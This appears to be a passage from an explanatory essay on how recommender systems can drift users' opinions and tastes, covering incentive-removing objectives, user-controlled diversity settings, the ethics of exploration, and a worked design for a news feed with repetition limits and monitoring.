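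In one of them, a person's opinions on two related topics would return to neutral if the system left them alone. With simple numbers filled in, the cost for each topic at any moment is

9x² − 6xu + u² = (u − 3x)²,

where x is the person's opinion and u is the position of the recommended content. The first term penalises extreme opinions, the second rewards content that agrees with the person, and the third penalises strong recommendations. The cost can never be below zero, and the system reaches zero by always showing content three times as extreme as the person's current view. If the two opinions reinforce each other, someone who starts at 0.1 on both topics is at about 0.45 after one unit of time and 2 after two units. The system gets a perfect score while the person's opinions grow without limit, even though the objective includes a penalty for extreme opinions.

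In another example, no best policy exists. The person's inner belief is neutral, but their current opinion is 1, and the system gains by making that opinion fade more slowly. If the opinion fades by 10% per unit of time, the system's total gain is 0.95. Slowing the fading to 1% raises the gain to 0.995, and slowing it further brings the gain closer to 1, but stopping it altogether drops the gain to zero. A computer searching for the best policy would therefore keep slowing the fading, which would keep the person away from their own belief for longer and longer.

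Mariano and Frasca find three other kinds of failure. The best policy can exist but leave some opinions unstable, and a correction for people's inner beliefs can fail to remove that instability or be impossible to calculate. They recommend treating their condition on the weights as a guardrail. This is useful because a designer can check the condition before the system has any users, whereas exploration has no comparable check.

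However, the guardrail depends on how accurate its model is. The method assumes that the system observes everyone's opinions exactly, knows who influences whom and can recommend content at any position, however extreme. On a real platform, opinions would stop becoming more extreme when the feed ran out of more extreme content. The system would also have to estimate people's opinions and their influence on each other from their reactions, which would again require exploration.

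### Removing the reason to influence people

A designer may not want to say which opinions people should hold, or even that people should keep their current ones. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose an objective that gives the system no credit for gains it makes by changing people. They call a person's preferences a "delicate" state, meaning that a good reward for them is hard to specify and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm.

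The method needs a default action. The system calculates how many clicks an alternative would bring if the person's preferences developed as they would have under the default. The two-topic reader gives about 91 clicks in 100 rounds of cooking posts, because those posts build an interest in cooking, and 60 in 100 rounds of astronomy posts. If astronomy is the default, the system uses the new objective to score the cooking plan as if the reader's click rate on cooking had stayed at 40%. The cooking plan then scores 40 clicks, fewer than the 60 for astronomy, so the system shows astronomy.

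*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes the same remedy for user opinions, which is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts instead of the clicks people actually make. Changed opinions then don't affect the system's score. *Discovering Agents* (2022) identifies a way this can fail. Companies usually build such models from past clicks, so if the feed changes how people react, those reactions enter the data, the predictions change and the system again has an incentive to influence opinions. A platform that retrains its model every night would have this problem unless it kept the feed's influence out of the training data.

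The calculation is also hard to check, because nobody can show a reader cooking posts and observe their interests developing as if the posts were about astronomy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that for effects lasting more than one step, the designer can't identify the quantity the objective depends on even with experiments, and so has to trust a model of the user.

A system with no incentive to change people can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the person's state is also stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when influences come from many directions. Tastes aren't stable in the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, where even the Oracle, which isn't designed to change anyone, drives interests to extremes. A limit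 on repeated exposure could guard against this accidental drift, and so complement an objective that removes the incentive to influence people.

### Giving the setting to the reader

The right amount of randomness differs from person to person, so an obvious option is to let each person set it. Kapoor and colleagues built a slider that does this for political balance, and the European Board for Digital Services lists similar settings among the measures that platforms and outside groups report. A control like this also takes account of people's own judgement about how they want to change, which no formula in this field does.

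Under the slider's default, a reader who clicks mostly on one side would get 80% of articles from that side and 20% from the other. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, if this reader's prejudice is 0.2 and has the same weight as the articles, their opinion settles at 0.40, compared with 0.60 in a feed that shows only one side. A reader with a prejudice of 0.6 wouldn't move at all, on average. The default therefore best suits people with fairly strong views, and a reader with mild views would need to narrow the limits to 40% and 60% to avoid drifting.

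There is little evidence about how people would use such a control. Kapoor and colleagues call choosing the limits an open problem and note that asking users to set them may not always be feasible or desirable. In Bianchi's film recommender, turning exploration on made the films in a list less alike, lowering their average similarity from 0.34 to 0.26 for the longest lists and histories. This confirms the switch works, but the test involved no real users.

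Drift can also undermine the control. Someone whose feed has already made them more partisan may use the slider to make the feed more partisan still. If the platform asked people for a setting when they joined, and showed them that original setting whenever they changed it, they could at least notice the difference. People without any control can still use the platform less, as in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*.

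### Is exploring an experiment on people?

When a system shows someone a post to find out how they react, it is running a small experiment on them, usually without telling them. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues apply three principles from research ethics to such systems: respecting autonomy, minimising risk, and distributing risk fairly. They argue that autonomous experiments raise problems of their own, partly because some common safeguards don't work well on them. One likely reason is that a review board can examine a planned study with two versions of a web page, but a bandit algorithm chooses its own trials, thousands of times a second.

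*The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* notes that research institutions must review experiments on people and their informed consent procedures, while companies don't have to meet the same standards.

The usual reply is that exploiting influences people too. A feed that never experiments still decides what people see, and may do so based on early mistakes. The harm can also fall on particular groups. *Ethical Bandits* (Rombach, Liberali and Li, 2025) studies sites that have to choose a few items to feature for everyone, without using sensitive data about visitors. The more a standard bandit algorithm learns on such a site, the more it favours the majority. Suppose 80% of visitors click only on sport, 20% click only on opera, and each group clicks half the time when it sees its own topic. A system that has finished learning always features sport and gets 40 clicks per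 100 visits, while opera fans never see their topic. Alternating the two would serve both groups equally but get only 25 clicks.

Under EU law, too, the effect on the person may matter more than whether the system was exploring. In draft guidelines on how the Digital Services Act fits with data protection law, the European Data Protection Board (2025) says that showing someone specific content could count as an automated "decision" about them, notably when the consequences are serious. This would apply whether the system chose the content to learn something or because it expected a click.

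This reply is right that refusing to explore isn't a neutral choice, but that doesn't justify every kind of exploration. An exploratory post often burdens one person to benefit others, while an exploitative one is at least the system's best guess at what that person will respond to. The three principles suggest practical limits. Telling people about random posts and letting them opt out would respect their autonomy. Drawing those posts from a moderated pool would reduce the risk, as would using an adaptive method, which according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business exposes fewer people to the worse option than a test with fixed groups. Fairness would require capping how many trial posts each person sees, since newcomers otherwise get most of them.

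Randomness meant to limit drift has a stronger justification than ordinary exploration, because it is supposed to benefit the person who sees it. The system also doesn't need to learn from it. A platform could show people varied posts and keep their behaviour afterwards out of its training data, so that they get the variety without the system learning how to change them.

### A design for one news feed

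Suppose a news site shows each reader 20 posts a day from ten topics and wants to limit its influence without giving up personalisation. The following design combines the safeguards above. The numbers are illustrative starting points.

| Choice | Setting | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict the next click or rating only | Training doesn't reveal the gains from changing readers |
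| Exploration rule | Thompson sampling fills 18 of the 20 places | The limit on repetition does more against drift than UCB's extra exploration would |
| Random posts | The other two places, with topics drawn evenly | Two unfamiliar posts a day drive few readers away |
| Pool | Recent articles that have passed moderation, grouped by topic | Interest spreads within a topic but not between topics |
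| Limit on repetition | At most five posts a day on any topic | Drift comes mainly from repetition |
| Political balance | Each side gets 20% to 80% of political posts, and readers can change this | Readers move towards what they see |
| Monitoring | Surveys outside the feed, including readers who quit | People's answers reveal changes that clicks don't |

Thompson sampling is a better choice than UCB here because its choices involve chance, so auditors can estimate how likely each article was to appear and use that to measure its effects. UCB would show the same articles every time in the same situation. For the random places, the site draws a topic first and then an article within it, so that topics with many articles don't dominate. For the same reason, the site should judge how varied its catalogue is by counting topics, not articles.

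The limit on repetition accounts for most of the design's effect. A reader might click on 60% of posts on their favourite topic, 55%, 50% and 45% on the next three, and 35% on the rest. A feed that showed only the favourite would get 12 clicks a day at first. This design would show five posts on each of the top three topics, three on the fourth and two random ones, and would get 10.3 clicks.

Now suppose the reader follows the click-and-skip rule of Jiang and colleagues, with a step of 0.01, and changes by the average amount at every showing. After 30 days of the unlimited feed, the reader clicks on nearly 99% of posts about the favourite topic and makes almost 20 clicks a day. Under the limit, the rate for that topic rises only to about 70%, and the total is about 11 clicks a day. The limit now reduces clicks by nearly nine a day, up from fewer than two, because the unlimited feed has made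 the reader easier to please. A company that tested the limit for a month would see engagement fall sharply and might well abandon the limit, even though the extra clicks came from the change it was meant to prevent.

The limit slows this reader's drift but doesn't stop it. Even with a stricter limit of three posts a day, the reader's click rate would reach 88% in nearly four months instead of about 70 days. The site therefore needs to measure whether people are changing while there is still time to adjust the feed. It could survey readers when they join and every three months after that.

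The site could test whether the limit reduces drift by randomly assigning readers a maximum of three, five or eight posts per topic. If readers allowed eight change no more than those allowed three, repetition isn't causing much drift and the site can relax the limit. If they change more, the site should tighten it.

The political setting needs its own test because it depends on an assumption that could be badly wrong. Under biased assimilation, posts from the other side push readers further away, so the 20% minimum would make partisan readers more partisan. The site could give some readers a 5% minimum and compare their opinions with those of the other readers after six months. If the readers with the 20% minimum had moved further from the other side than those with the 5% minimum, the site should lower the minimum for everyone who hadn't asked for it.
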